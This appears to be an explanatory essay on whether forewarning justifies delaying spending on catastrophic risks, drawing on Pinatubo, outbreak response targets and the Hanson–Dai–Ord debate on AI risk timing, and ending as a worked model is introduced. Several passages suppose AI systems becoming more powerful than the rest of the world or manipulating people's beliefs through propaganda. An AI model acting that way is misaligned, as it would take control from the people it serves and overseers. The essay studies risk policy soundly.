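# Forewarning as a reason to delay spending on catastrophic risks whose probability can rise suddenly

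## What forewarning is and why it bears on when to spend

Forewarning is evidence, received before a catastrophe, that its probability has risen or is about to rise. It affects when to spend because some catastrophic risks are very small in most years but can become large within weeks or months. People can pay for protection against such a risk before any warning (advance preparation), or they can monitor the risk and pay only after a warning (a reactive strategy).

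Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, had been quiet for some 500 years when steam explosions broke out on it on 2 April 1991. On 15 June it produced one of the largest eruptions of the twentieth century, with about a million people living in the region. A funder in 1980 could have paid to strengthen roofs in the surrounding towns and move villages off the slopes, but might well have expected no benefit within a lifetime. The Philippine and American governments did most of their spending after the volcano became active, and on the whole this worked. *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997), a fact sheet from the US Geological Survey, puts evacuation, food and housing at about $40 million and the scientists' work during the crisis at under $1.5 million, against at least 5,000 lives and $250 million of property saved. It also gives a rough figure of $15 million for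 the portable instruments and earlier studies that made the forecasts possible, so about a quarter of the total had to be spent before Pinatubo became active.

The hazard rate of a catastrophe is the chance per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. For large earthquakes, seismologists mostly assume that the average past rate holds every year, according to USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*. Asteroid risk is also roughly constant over time, according to EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*. If the rate is flat, a reactive strategy has no change to respond to. Waiting becomes a serious option when the rate rises sharply, as at Pinatubo, where it was negligible for centuries and then very high for ten weeks.

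Sometimes the estimated risk jumps even though the underlying risk has not changed. A commenter in the forum discussion *Stable and Unstable Risks* imagines an asteroid that will strike in 2015 and that astronomers first see in 2014. The asteroid was on course all along, but the estimated risk jumps when astronomers detect it, and it can fall again if an emergency mission succeeds. Funders have only the estimate to go on, so when they decide whether to spend, a jump in the estimate alone looks the same as a jump in the underlying risk. However, a better telescope could have found the asteroid decades earlier, whereas no instrument could have detected Pinatubo's unrest before it began.

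### How much warning is enough

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the catastrophe. Response time is the time between the decision to act and the moment when protection works. A reactive strategy protects people only if

*lead time > delay in deciding + response time.*

Forewarning is usable only if someone communicates it in time and persuasively enough that decision-makers act. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) found these requirements recurring across decades of writing on warning in American intelligence. A warning that arrives after the last moment for action does not help, and Proctor quotes a former intelligence officer who called that sort of warning "entertainment". A reading that a scientist records but tells no one about also does not start the warning period.

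At Pinatubo the condition was only just met. Newhall, one of the volcanologists who worked on the crisis, recalls in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't* (2021) that the volcano had no instruments on it in April 1991. The authorities learned of the steam explosions because a few Catholic sisters and Aetas, the indigenous people of the mountain, saw them and went promptly to Manila. The American team needed approval from the US aid agency, which took two weeks and the ambassador's intervention. Many officials remained sceptical until 12 June, when smaller but spectacular eruptions convinced most of them, and evacuations were still going on early on the 15th. Deciding and evacuating took up about all of the ten weeks of lead time, and nobody knew beforehand how long the lead time would be. In Newhall's image, scientists can tell that the fuse is burning but not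 how long it is. A funder who plans to react is therefore comparing a response time that planners can estimate with a lead time that they mostly cannot.

Response time also varies from one measure to the next, so the same warning can be long enough for one and too short for another. Crews flew aircraft out of the nearby American bases in time. But most of the roughly 400 people killed in the eruption died when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon that arrived the same day. Strengthening roofs across several provinces in ten weeks was hardly feasible, so the reactive strategy would have failed for them.

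A fishery model gives the same result in a more general form. *Turning back from the brink* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2010) summarises work by Biggs, Carpenter and Brock on how close a lake or sea can come to an abrupt ecological collapse before managers lose the chance to stop it. Managers can act even after the collapse has started if they can change its cause quickly, as they can with fishing pressure. They have to begin long before the collapse if the change is gradual, as with restoring shoreline habitat, but the model's warning indicators rose sharply only once the collapse was under way.

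More money does not always shorten the response. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord describes work with "serial depth", whose stages have to follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. A long chain of research may be like this, and if so, a large sum released on the day of the warning will not get it done in the time available.

The delay in deciding is easier to shorten, at least in principle. A trigger is a value of a monitored indicator, fixed in advance, at which a stated action is due. Setting one lets people argue about what to do during the quiet years. At Pinatubo, scientists had agreed alert levels and drawn evacuation circles around the summit, but raising the level was still a judgement. When the head of the Philippine volcano institute declared the highest level on 9 June, some of his colleagues thought it premature. Newhall believes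 the institute's head could have lost his job if the volcano had gone quiet. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* similarly argues that a small AI disaster would prompt a useful reaction only if people had begun preparing beforehand.

### The exposed window

Even where a reactive strategy usually works, there is a period when the risk has risen but the protection is not yet in place. This exposed window is the sum of the delay in noticing the rise, the delay in deciding and the response time. It is longer than the delays in the lead-time condition because it starts when the risk rises rather than at the warning. If the hazard rate jumps to 10% a year and the window lasts six months, there is roughly a 5% chance that the catastrophe happens before the protection is in place, however much money is in reserve. Cutting the window to one month brings the chance below 1%.

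Public health agencies measure something close to this with their 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days from the first case to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven more to complete the early response (Global Health NOW, 2026). 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) analysed 148 outbreaks. Countries detected 62% of them on time, notified the authorities on time in 75% and completed the early response on time in 47%. They met all three targets in 28%. The most common obstacle was a lack of resources at the response stage, which affected 30% of outbreaks. These countries had signed up to work on their speed, so their figures may be better than those of most countries.

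Individual cases can differ considerably from the averages. In Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, the first case occurred on 5 August, detection and notification on 17 September, and the early response on 26 September, according to a presentation from IANPHI (2023), the international association of public health institutes. Of those 52 days, 43 passed before detection, so a faster response team would have saved little time.

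### Warning of what?

People use the word "warning" for situations that call for quite different spending. At Pinatubo in April 1991, the signs meant an eruption had become much more likely. An earthquake alert means the earthquake has already happened somewhere else and the shaking is on its way. ShakeAlert, the American West Coast system, detects the fast, weaker waves and sends an alert before the slower, destructive ones arrive. USGS's *Comparison of Earthquake Early Warning Systems and the National Volcano Early Warning* (2023) gives the warning time as seconds to tens of seconds for earthquakes, and minutes to months for volcanoes.

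Cold War intelligence officers made the same distinction, as Proctor recounts. Strategic warning came before an attack, preferably while the enemy was still preparing it, and tactical warning came once the attack had begun, at any point from launch to impact. Only strategic warning is the kind of forewarning that matters for delaying spending. Twenty seconds' warning of an earthquake gives people time to get under a table, but the table and the building code that keeps the ceiling up must already be in place.

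Some catastrophes come without notice of either kind. Most earthquakes have no precursors, according to USGS. Several decades ago, small tremors and odd animal behaviour led to a forecast in China, and many people slept outdoors and survived the earthquake that followed. China's next large earthquake came with no such signs. Any measures that will help against a risk like this have to be in place before it strikes.

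Signals can also fail by giving a false alarm when risk hasn't risen or by missing a real rise. Tremors like those that preceded the successful Chinese forecast are rarely followed by a large earthquake. USGS puts the worldwide chance that an earthquake is followed by a bigger one nearby within a week at about 5%, so a city that evacuated after every tremor would do so unnecessarily about 19 times in 20. Pinatubo may have had a missed warning. The Catholic sisters reported earthquakes there in August 1990, eight months before the steam explosions, but the report was lost in the aftermath of a large earthquake elsewhere on the island. If rising magma caused those tremors, which nobody established, the noticing delay was far longer than the official chronology suggests.

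Whether a signal counts as forewarning depends on which event one is trying to avoid. A confirmed case of Sudan virus means the disaster has already begun for the first village affected, but for the rest of the world it is evidence that a pandemic has become more likely, with weeks or months left to act.

### Four uses of money

Money for a risk of this kind can pay for monitoring, standby capacity or advance preparation, or it can go into a fund for later use. Forewarning makes it possible to postpone only some of these uses.

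Monitoring has to begin before the warning comes, because monitoring produces the warning. For years, American practice was to bring modern instruments to a volcano once it showed signs of unrest. USGS's *An assessment of volcanic threat and monitoring capabilities in the United States* (2005) describes the result as "playing catch up", because crews install equipment while the unrest escalates and miss the early stages that forecasters most need. Each volcano also has its own normal level of small earthquakes and gas emissions, and observers can recognise a departure from normal only if they have recorded the quiet years. In 2005, only about half of the most threatening American volcanoes had even basic real-time sensors. In 2023, USGS still described monitoring as insufficient at many of the country's 161 potentially active volcanoes.

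Standby capacity means people, factories, plans or stocks kept ready so that a later response is faster. One example is the mobile team that flew to Pinatubo, which the United States had set up after the disasters at Mount St. Helens in 1980 and Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985. The warnings it issued with Philippine colleagues led to the evacuation of more than 75,000 people, according to USGS (1997). A larger example is EU FAB, a network of vaccine plants that the European Union pays to stay operational between emergencies. HaDEA (2022), the EU agency that ran the tender, gave its budget as €160 million a year, and the contracts that HaDEA (2023) announced reserve capacity for 325 million doses a year. That comes to about €0.50 per dose of capacity for each year without a pandemic. Standby capacity has to exist before the warning, so forewarning is not a reason to delay spending on it.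 But standby capacity shortens the response time, so more of the other measures can wait.

Those other measures are advance preparation, such as strengthening roofs, relocating villages, and making and storing vaccine before anyone is ill. Forewarning can allow a government to postpone spending on each measure if the lead time is long enough to carry it out.

Saving the money is attractive partly because the fund grows. Ord notes that at a few per cent a year after inflation, it buys twice as much labour two or three decades later. Saving also has option value, the benefit of keeping a decision open until more is known. Ord describes someone who works for a decade on the safety of self-improving AI and then learns that another danger, or another part of the same one, mattered more. Saved money can still go to whatever turns out to matter. The economist Robin Hanson has made a general case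 for waiting, and formal models calculate when the gain from waiting exceeds the danger of being exposed in the meantime. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, starts from the opposite presumption, that earlier work is better if all else is equal, partly because nobody knows when a given risk will arrive.

A saved fund is worth having only if people can draw on it quickly. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* includes emergency money that local authorities can reach immediately among its remedies for slow outbreak response. The scientists at Pinatubo ran out of cash early, and could continue on credit cards and IOUs because they happened to be staying at an American air base.

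### Preventing the rise and responding to it

The points above apply to measures that work after the probability has risen. Measures meant to stop it from rising have to be taken earlier. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) distinguish prevention, which keeps a catastrophe from starting, from response, which keeps it from becoming global, and resilience, which keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. They write that prevention is "necessarily done in advance".

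For deciding when to spend, it is more useful to divide measures by whether they act before or after the probability rises than by whether they act before or after the catastrophe, which may come well after the rise. Safety rules in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and limits on who can obtain dangerous information keep the probability low. Once it has risen, evacuation, emergency vaccination and the deflection of an approaching asteroid reduce the risk or limit the harm. An evacuation or a vaccine order can wait for evidence that the probability has risen, but laboratory safety cannot, because the pathogen may already have escaped by the time the evidence arrives.

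Pinatubo makes the reactive strategy look better than it would for a risk that people create. Nobody could have prevented the eruption, so governments gave up no chance of prevention by waiting. When people create the risk, a funder who saves everything for the response gives up the chance to fund prevention, and has to weigh that loss against the option value of the fund. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it is usually best to put substantial money into all three layers (prevention, response and resilience), though they acknowledge that the boundaries are blurred and that work done in advance can also strengthen the response.

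Evidence that the probability will rise later is a partial exception, because it can leave time for prevention. But the prevention has to be in place before the rise, not just before the catastrophe. A government that learns that a dangerous pathogen will be easy to make in two years has two years to decide on controls and put them in place. If it takes longer, it has to rely on its vaccine plants.

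## The arguments for waiting and for starting early

Most of the general debate about waiting has been about artificial intelligence, between people who disagree about how soon machines will match human abilities and whether anyone will foresee it. Little of the debate depends on the details of AI. People mostly disagree about how long the lead time will be and whether a large late effort can replace a smaller early one.

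Hanson treats waiting as the default and gives two reasons for it in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. The first is that people will know more later. In 2019 nobody knew what structure advanced AI systems would have, or how firms would buy and use them. When engineers look for failures that have never happened, for instance in nuclear plants, they start from a particular design and ask what follows if this pipe bursts or that strut breaks. The second reason is that saved resources grow. Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, applies this to research, since a sum invested now pays for far more analysis later. Some problems may offer unusual leverage to people who start early, but Hanson thinks those people have to show that theirs does.

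Both reasons apply just as well to a risk that strikes without notice, where waiting would be fatal. So Hanson's case also depends on the claim that most problems give forewarning by first appearing in a small form. Cars crash often and each crash kills few people, so engineers can study real crashes before deciding what to fix. In the 2022 post, Hanson imagines an AI that schedules a firm's taxis and stops sending them where passengers are waiting. The firm notices quickly and replaces it. Small failures protect against a catastrophe only if they resemble it and come early enough to leave time for a response. Hanson grants that some problems give no such notice, and thinks the big question about AI is what fraction of its problems give none.

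Hanson also imagines somebody in the year 1000 setting people to work on nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. The effort would have been absurd, and he concludes that it makes sense to build up a research field only when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until people need it. This is the lead-time condition applied to a research field. But the analogy shows only that a start can be a thousand years too early. It supported waiting in 2019 because Hanson also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and forecasts have shortened a great deal since. If a field takes 20 years to build and people will need it in 25, then by Hanson's rule they should start almost at once.

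Hanson's proposal amounts to a reactive strategy with a small monitoring budget. He thinks some people should always be asking whether the time has come to start, and he told AI Impacts that a dozen could be enough and a hundred might be justified. He also suggested a tracking system so that everyone else would know when to begin.

### Lumps and small steps

Hanson makes one large exception, for a scenario that he and others call "foom", which he describes in a 2017 blog post. A small team finds an improvement that lets its AI system find further improvements, and within hours to months the system is more powerful than the rest of the world put together. Hanson expects the law, competition, social norms and politics that normally keep firms and governments in check to do the same for AI systems that improve gradually alongside many rivals. But they might not restrain a system that powerful.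 The lead time would be close to zero, so safety would depend on the design the team started with, and work on that design would have to be done beforehand.

The likelihood of such a jump depends on what Hanson calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few big pieces rather than many small ones. Suppose the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If it comes in a single lump, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't already, and a nearly 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Hanson accepts that odds like these would justify preparing now. If it takes many small steps, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and it might take 10% more or less time than expected.

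A simple calculation gives the same figure. Suppose there are 100 steps, each taking two years on average and each as unpredictable, relative to its length, as the single lump. The total still averages 200 years, but its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is only 20 years. People can also count the steps. If protection takes 20 years to build, they can plan to start building at the 80th step, when about 40 years remain on average. The chance that the last 20 steps take less than 20 years is then about 0.3%. If they start at the 85th step, the chance of running out of time is about 8%. Either way, the money can stay invested for well over a century.

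Smooth progress gives usable forewarning only if observers know roughly where the danger begins and the pace does not pick up too much on the way there. The calculation assumes that somebody knows there are 100 steps. Hanson acknowledges that people with no idea how close they are face something like the random arrival of the single lump, even if progress is smooth. He relied on AI researchers with long experience, who could list the many problems that their systems still could not handle. The calculation also assumes a roughly steady pace. If the last 20 steps go five times as fast, they take about eight years, and a 20-year response that began at the 80th step finishes about 12 years too late.

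Hanson argues that progress comes in small pieces, citing evidence that the most-cited academic papers account for a relatively small share of all citations in every field. The best locomotives since about 1800 also improved fairly smoothly. He grants that AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at the board game Go, was a large single advance, but thinks it was in line with others over the previous 70 years of computing. This is reasonable evidence about typical innovation but weaker evidence about the largest jumps, because they can happen even if they make up a small share of all progress, and one would be enough to create a sudden lead. Hanson would like direct measurements of how much a better architecture improves an AI system. A gain of 10% would fit his view, while a factor of 100 would make a sudden lead plausible.

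### Urgency without a sudden jump

Dai (2019) answered Hanson's 2017 post in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, giving four reasons to hurry that do not require foom. The reasons concern value alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people value.

Property rights may not protect people from machines far more capable than they are, whether there is one such machine or many. That would make the outcome worse, but it is not by itself a reason to start early, since Hanson could accept it and still wait for signs of trouble. Dai's point about competition bears more directly on timing. Alignment is an extra constraint that probably makes a system more expensive to design and run, so if the first human-level systems are built without it, aligned ones may never catch up. Alignment would then have to be ready before those first systems are released, which makes it, like laboratory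 safety, a measure that must be in place before the risk rises.

Dai also expects AIs' control of the economy to grow at a pace that may be fast for people, even if slow for machines, which would shorten the lead time. Superintelligent systems might also follow soon after human-level ones and be able to change people's beliefs through propaganda or clever argument. In that case, people might be warned in time but would become steadily less able to decide what to do.

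In the discussion under the post, Hanson replied that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". He allowed that some problems take a certain amount of time whatever the resources, but did not think this was one of them. If he is right, money saved until the warning would do almost as much good as money spent earlier. Other participants thought research often does not work that way. One wrote that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Another guessed that the output of a software project is proportional to the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, a job that takes ten programmers ten years would need 100,000 programmers to finish in two years, and ten billion to finish in one.

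An exception also came up in the discussion. Some problems, such as public-key encryption, need a single breakthrough that a small team can make, so each additional team adds another chance of success. If each team has a 2% chance per year, the chance that at least one of fifty independent teams succeeds in a year is about 64%. Late money can therefore speed up research when many teams can search in parallel, but it helps much less when each stage depends on the one before. The programmer formula is only a guess, but Hanson offered no evidence for his premise either.

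Dai thought the response time for AI could be extremely long. The safest approaches seemed to require answers to hard philosophical problems, which might take a century, so people who waited for a clear ten-year warning before starting would have little hope. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected useful work to begin once people could see the actual systems.

Dai also questioned whether the relevant resource can be saved. A funder can save money, but researchers who delay their work do not increase the number of researchers available later, and the field was already shorter of qualified people than of money. A fund released in a crisis, when other funders are also spending, might therefore buy little. This is a strong objection to holding only cash, but it is weaker against a plan that uses the waiting years to train people.

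### Which kinds of work can wait

In 2014, Ord approached the question by distinguishing between kinds of work. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to address it. Ord calls this nearsightedness, and thinks it could plausibly cut the value of specific research done decades early to less than a tenth of what it would be later. Early research might address the wrong problem, other people might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it easy, and up to this point Ord and Hanson agree.

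Four other factors favour earlier work. The first is course setting, which means checking whether an effort is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, and this helps more the sooner it happens. The second is self-improvement, which covers training, better organisation and anything else that brings a lasting increase in capacity with little upkeep. The third is growth, which means using labour now to get more labour later. The fourth is serial depth, the need to do some stages of work one after another. Ord is least certain of this one, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

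Ord's biggest practical difference from Hanson is over growth. Invested money may only double in 25 years, whereas a movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in that time. Ord thinks an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours later. This growth levels off once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. But while the growth lasts, building a movement is a much better way to save than a bank account, and it has to begin long before the warning. Hanson's year-1000 analogy counts against training specialists for a problem nobody understands, but has less force against gathering supporters, influence and money, which can go to whatever turns out to matter.

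Ord therefore recommended putting more into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and more into direct research after that. Based on a survey of experts, he estimated that most of the AI risk was about 25 to 35 years away. His advice depends on a lead time of about that long, because recruiting people doesn't reduce the risk if the catastrophe comes before they have done any direct work. He made an exception for early research that helps establish whether a risk is credible.

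By March 2026 the expected dates were closer. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people justifies such a wide range, and that planning around any single year is a mistake.

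Waiting has option value only if we learn more before the deadline, and Ord thinks this uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only blunt and hasty responses remain. He compares a government that assumes a late date to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview from July 2026, lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual among the errors. The volcano comparison supports Ord less than it seems to, because a mayor with good instruments and a tested evacuation plan could reasonably leave the town where it is and wait for the tremors. Ord's conclusion requires a warning that comes late and a response that takes years, and he gives reasons to expect both with AI.

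He thinks some people should still choose slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book project keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time. He thinks governments and academics do too little to hedge against transformative AI arriving early, while specialists in AI risk may be neglecting slower projects.

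### How much weight early dates deserve

Hedging means giving early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify, and Cotton-Barratt offered a way to calculate how much more in a 2015 paper. It compares extra safety work aimed at human-level AI that arrives "soon" (within 20 years) with work aimed at AI that arrives "later" (in 20 to 70 years). Many people will have the chance to work on the later case, but only those working now can do anything about the soon one.

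The value of a little extra work on either case is the probability of the case multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves the problem. Cotton-Barratt assumes that people have very little idea how hard the problem is. Suppose it is equally likely to need 10 to 100 researcher-years, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, or 10,000 to 100,000. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, so the chance rises with the logarithm of the total. One more researcher-year adds about 0.1 percentage points if the total will be 100, and about 0.01 if it will be 1,000. The value of an extra researcher-year is therefore proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline.

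With S for soon and L for later, the relative value of soon-focused work is

*v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S),*

where *p* is the probability of the case and *n* is how relevant work done today is to it.

This first model assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much other people do later. A second model assumes the opposite extreme, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. Adding 1% to the work done so far then adds 1% to the eventual total, whenever the deadline falls, and with logarithmic returns that 1% is worth the same in both cases. But one researcher-year is a larger percentage of the work so far when less has been done, so the ratio becomes *p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)*, where *h* is the work done up to now.

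Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates for each ratio:

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p(S)/p(L)* | Probability, soon against later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n(S)/n(L)* | Relevance of today's work, soon against later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| *r(L)/r(S)* | Total resources, later against soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
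| *h(L)/h(S)* | Work done so far, later against soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Using the median estimates, soon-focused work is 3.3 times as valuable as later-focused work in the first model (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), even though the soon case is less than a quarter as likely. In the second model, it is only 0.66 times as valuable (0.22 × 3). Cotton-Barratt expects the true ratio to fall between these and tentatively concludes that the soon case deserves more work than it was getting.

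The estimates varied too much to support a firmer conclusion. In the first model, the lowest figures multiply to about 0.12 and the highest to about 153. Those are extreme combinations, but Cotton-Barratt notes that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the answer. The answer also depends on how the value of extra work changes as the total grows. If every researcher-year added the same chance of success regardless of the total, the factor of 10 would no longer apply, and soon-focused work would be worth only a third as much as later-focused work. If the value of an extra unit fell with the square root of the total, the two would be worth about the same.

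The factor of 10 also depends on an assumption about forewarning. The soon case receives few resources because there is little time to supply them. Suppose instead that a warning a few years beforehand brought in enough money and talent to raise the useful total tenfold. Then *r(L)/r(S)* would fall from 10 to 1, and later-focused work would be ahead by three to one. This would happen if Hanson were right that resources can replace time. So the direct case for favouring early scenarios holds only if the lead time is too short for a surge of effort, or a surge could achieve little.

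A participant in the discussion of Dai's post used similar reasoning to argue that if a gradual rise in risk would bring ten times the funding anyway, funders today should prepare for a sudden rise and leave the gradual one to more reluctant funders. A reply in the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines* adds that work aimed at AI arriving early tends to stay useful if AI arrives late, more so than the other way round. If this is true, a wrong guess about the date wastes less work than the nearsightedness Ord describes would suggest, but the reply is based on its writer's impression of past work.

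### Whether people will agree that the warning has come

Hanson's tracking system would help only if people acted on its readings. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that they would not. He cites a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. He thinks people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because it lets everyone know that everyone else knows it is time to leave. He predicts that no event will do this for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability, and that every sign short of the AI itself will be open to dispute.

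Yudkowsky argues partly that the signs carry little information. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argues that the most advanced team determines the date, while everyone else judges by how hard the work feels with current tools. A commenter on the essay compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Just before it does, the player still expects to need 20 more rolls. The hazard rate is flat, as in Hanson's single-lump case.

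Yudkowsky also thinks that informative signs would not produce agreement, so the delay in deciding would use up the lead time. He had noticed that donors who planned to give "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He points out that people who really meant to wait would have a schedule of what to start and when. If astronomers saw an alien fleet due to arrive in thirty years, nobody would accept "later" as a plan without such a schedule.

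Wright and Fermi show that experts can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough. But Yudkowsky chose them because they were wrong, so they are little evidence of how often experts see a breakthrough coming. Yudkowsky himself says that Fermi knew what was about to happen three months beforehand. Three months would be plenty if protection took one month to arrange, so the argument for acting now also depends on protection taking years to arrange.

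Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. Concern normally builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking silly. People took precautions against both the ozone hole and recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms), though Grace knows of no single moment when it became acceptable to worry about either. She concludes that the lack of an alarm is not in itself a reason to act immediately, and that people should weigh the evidence as it appears and correct for their bias towards calm.

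Grace's view requires enough lead time for this gradual persuasion, and she admits that the process is not obviously up to the challenge of AI. Her observation that people build fire alarms is more useful for a reactive strategy. People leave a dormitory when the alarm rings largely because some authority decided long ago that they must, at a time when it could make the rule without looking frightened. A trigger for a catastrophic risk could work in the same way if officials set it during a calm period and made the response compulsory. That would address much of Yudkowsky's worry about agreement, but it would not help if the indicators carry no information.

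### Early alarms and later credibility

Hanson also gives a reason to wait that does not depend on lumpiness. For 50 years, enthusiasts have said that it is time to colonise space, and the public has learned to discount them. He fears the same will happen with AI, so that when the danger is real, people who have heard about it for decades will wait too long. Each false alarm would then lengthen the delay between a true warning and a decision. Experiments and field studies can test whether false alarms have this effect.

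People who favour early work share some of this worry. Cotton-Barratt warned that a large effort built around AI coming soon could look silly if AI did not arrive soon, and could make it harder to win attention for the more likely case that it comes later. Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027, because the media reported the well-known scenario *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction when it was meant as an illustration. But this is mainly an argument about what to announce, since a funder can pay for research without telling the public that disaster is near.

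Hanson advises saying that a pipe could break rather than that it will, which he thinks is easier for 100 experts than for 100,000 fans. In the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters cannot rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Such careful wording protects credibility, but it may not get anyone to act. Hanson's example of experts who avoid exaggeration is computer security specialists. He thinks they are roughly right about the dangers and that most firms ignore them.

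## Models of when waiting is the better choice

Hanson and his critics argued mostly from analogies, but economists have studied the same question with explicit models since the 1970s, first for wild land and later for factories. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, considered whether to build on land when building is permanent and people will later know more about what the land is worth to them.

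### The bar for an irreversible outlay

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the land problem with two periods. To put numbers on it, suppose a resort would be worth 10 in the second period, while the untouched land will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with even odds. A planner who goes by averages compares 10 with 9 and builds straight away. A planner who holds off, finds out and then decides gets 10 half the time and 18 the other half, an average of 14. The difference of 4 is the option value of leaving the land alone:

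*option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve]),*

where E means the average over everything the planner might learn. Option value is never negative, because choosing after finding out is on average at least as good as choosing before. But keeping the option costs whatever the resort would have earned in the first period. If that comes to more than 4, the planner should build now.

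Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about firms in a 1994 book, and Fisher shows that the two option values are algebraically the same. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 to build. It will bring in 100 this year and then, with even odds, either 150 or 50 a year for ever. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth 1,100 today, so building now makes a profit of 100. A firm that waits a year loses the first 100 of income, but it then builds only if income has risen, for a profit of 650. After adjusting for the odds and a year's interest, waiting is worth about 295. Building now is better only if the factory costs less than about 640, whereas the usual rule of building whenever expected income exceeds cost would allow any cost below 1,100.

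As with the factory, money spent on much advance preparation, such as a sea wall or a stock of vaccine that expires, can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be small. A funder who expects better information soon should therefore spend only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

An OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for waiting to have value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Funders can most easily take the chance to learn for granted. Fisher points out that postponing has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and some facts cannot be learned that way. The investment economists Crouzet and Eberly give the example of a drug company that cannot know whether a drug works until it runs the trials. They show that uncertainty can then raise investment, because spending buys the information and the company can stop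 if the results are bad. A funder who doubts whether a new kind of air filter would stop an epidemic is in the same position, because waiting will not reveal whether the filter works, though it may reveal whether an epidemic is coming.

### When the damage is irreversible too

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, weighs a policy's unrecoverable cost against its "sunk benefit", the permanent damage it avoids. In his model, a pollutant's harm per unit drifts up and down at random, and a government can pay once to stop the emissions. If the future were certain, the government should act when the harm avoided is worth as much as the policy costs. With uncertainty, the harm avoided must be worth γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where γ falls as the harm becomes more volatile. With a discount rate of 4% and no upward trend, this factor is 2 at 20% annual volatility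 and about 3.7 at 40%.

That model includes no sudden changes, which helps explain why waiting does so well in it. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains the reasons for waiting and for acting early by asking which news would cause regret. A power company that has installed expensive scrubbers will regret them if the pollution turns out to be fairly harmless, so the possibility of good news is a reason to wait. If the pollutant stays in the air for decades and turns out to be very harmful, people will regret the emissions, so the possibility of bad news is a reason to act early.

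Pindyck's review of climate models found that those without a catastrophe generally favoured acting slowly. Adding a catastrophe could reverse this, but only if pollution made the catastrophe much more likely. In a 1994 model by Clarke and Reed, where the chance of catastrophe is the same whatever people do, the best policy is to pollute more, because the catastrophe will come anyway. Pindyck also warns that modellers largely assumed these catastrophes, with little evidence about how likely they are. The case for caution is stronger where nobody knows what level of pollution would trigger the catastrophe.

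The irreversibility of a catastrophe is therefore not enough to justify spending early. A funder still has to compare the chance of a catastrophe during the period of exposure with the savings from waiting.

### A worked condition for waiting

A small model illustrates the comparison. It is not a published result, and its figures are round numbers rather than estimates of any real risk.

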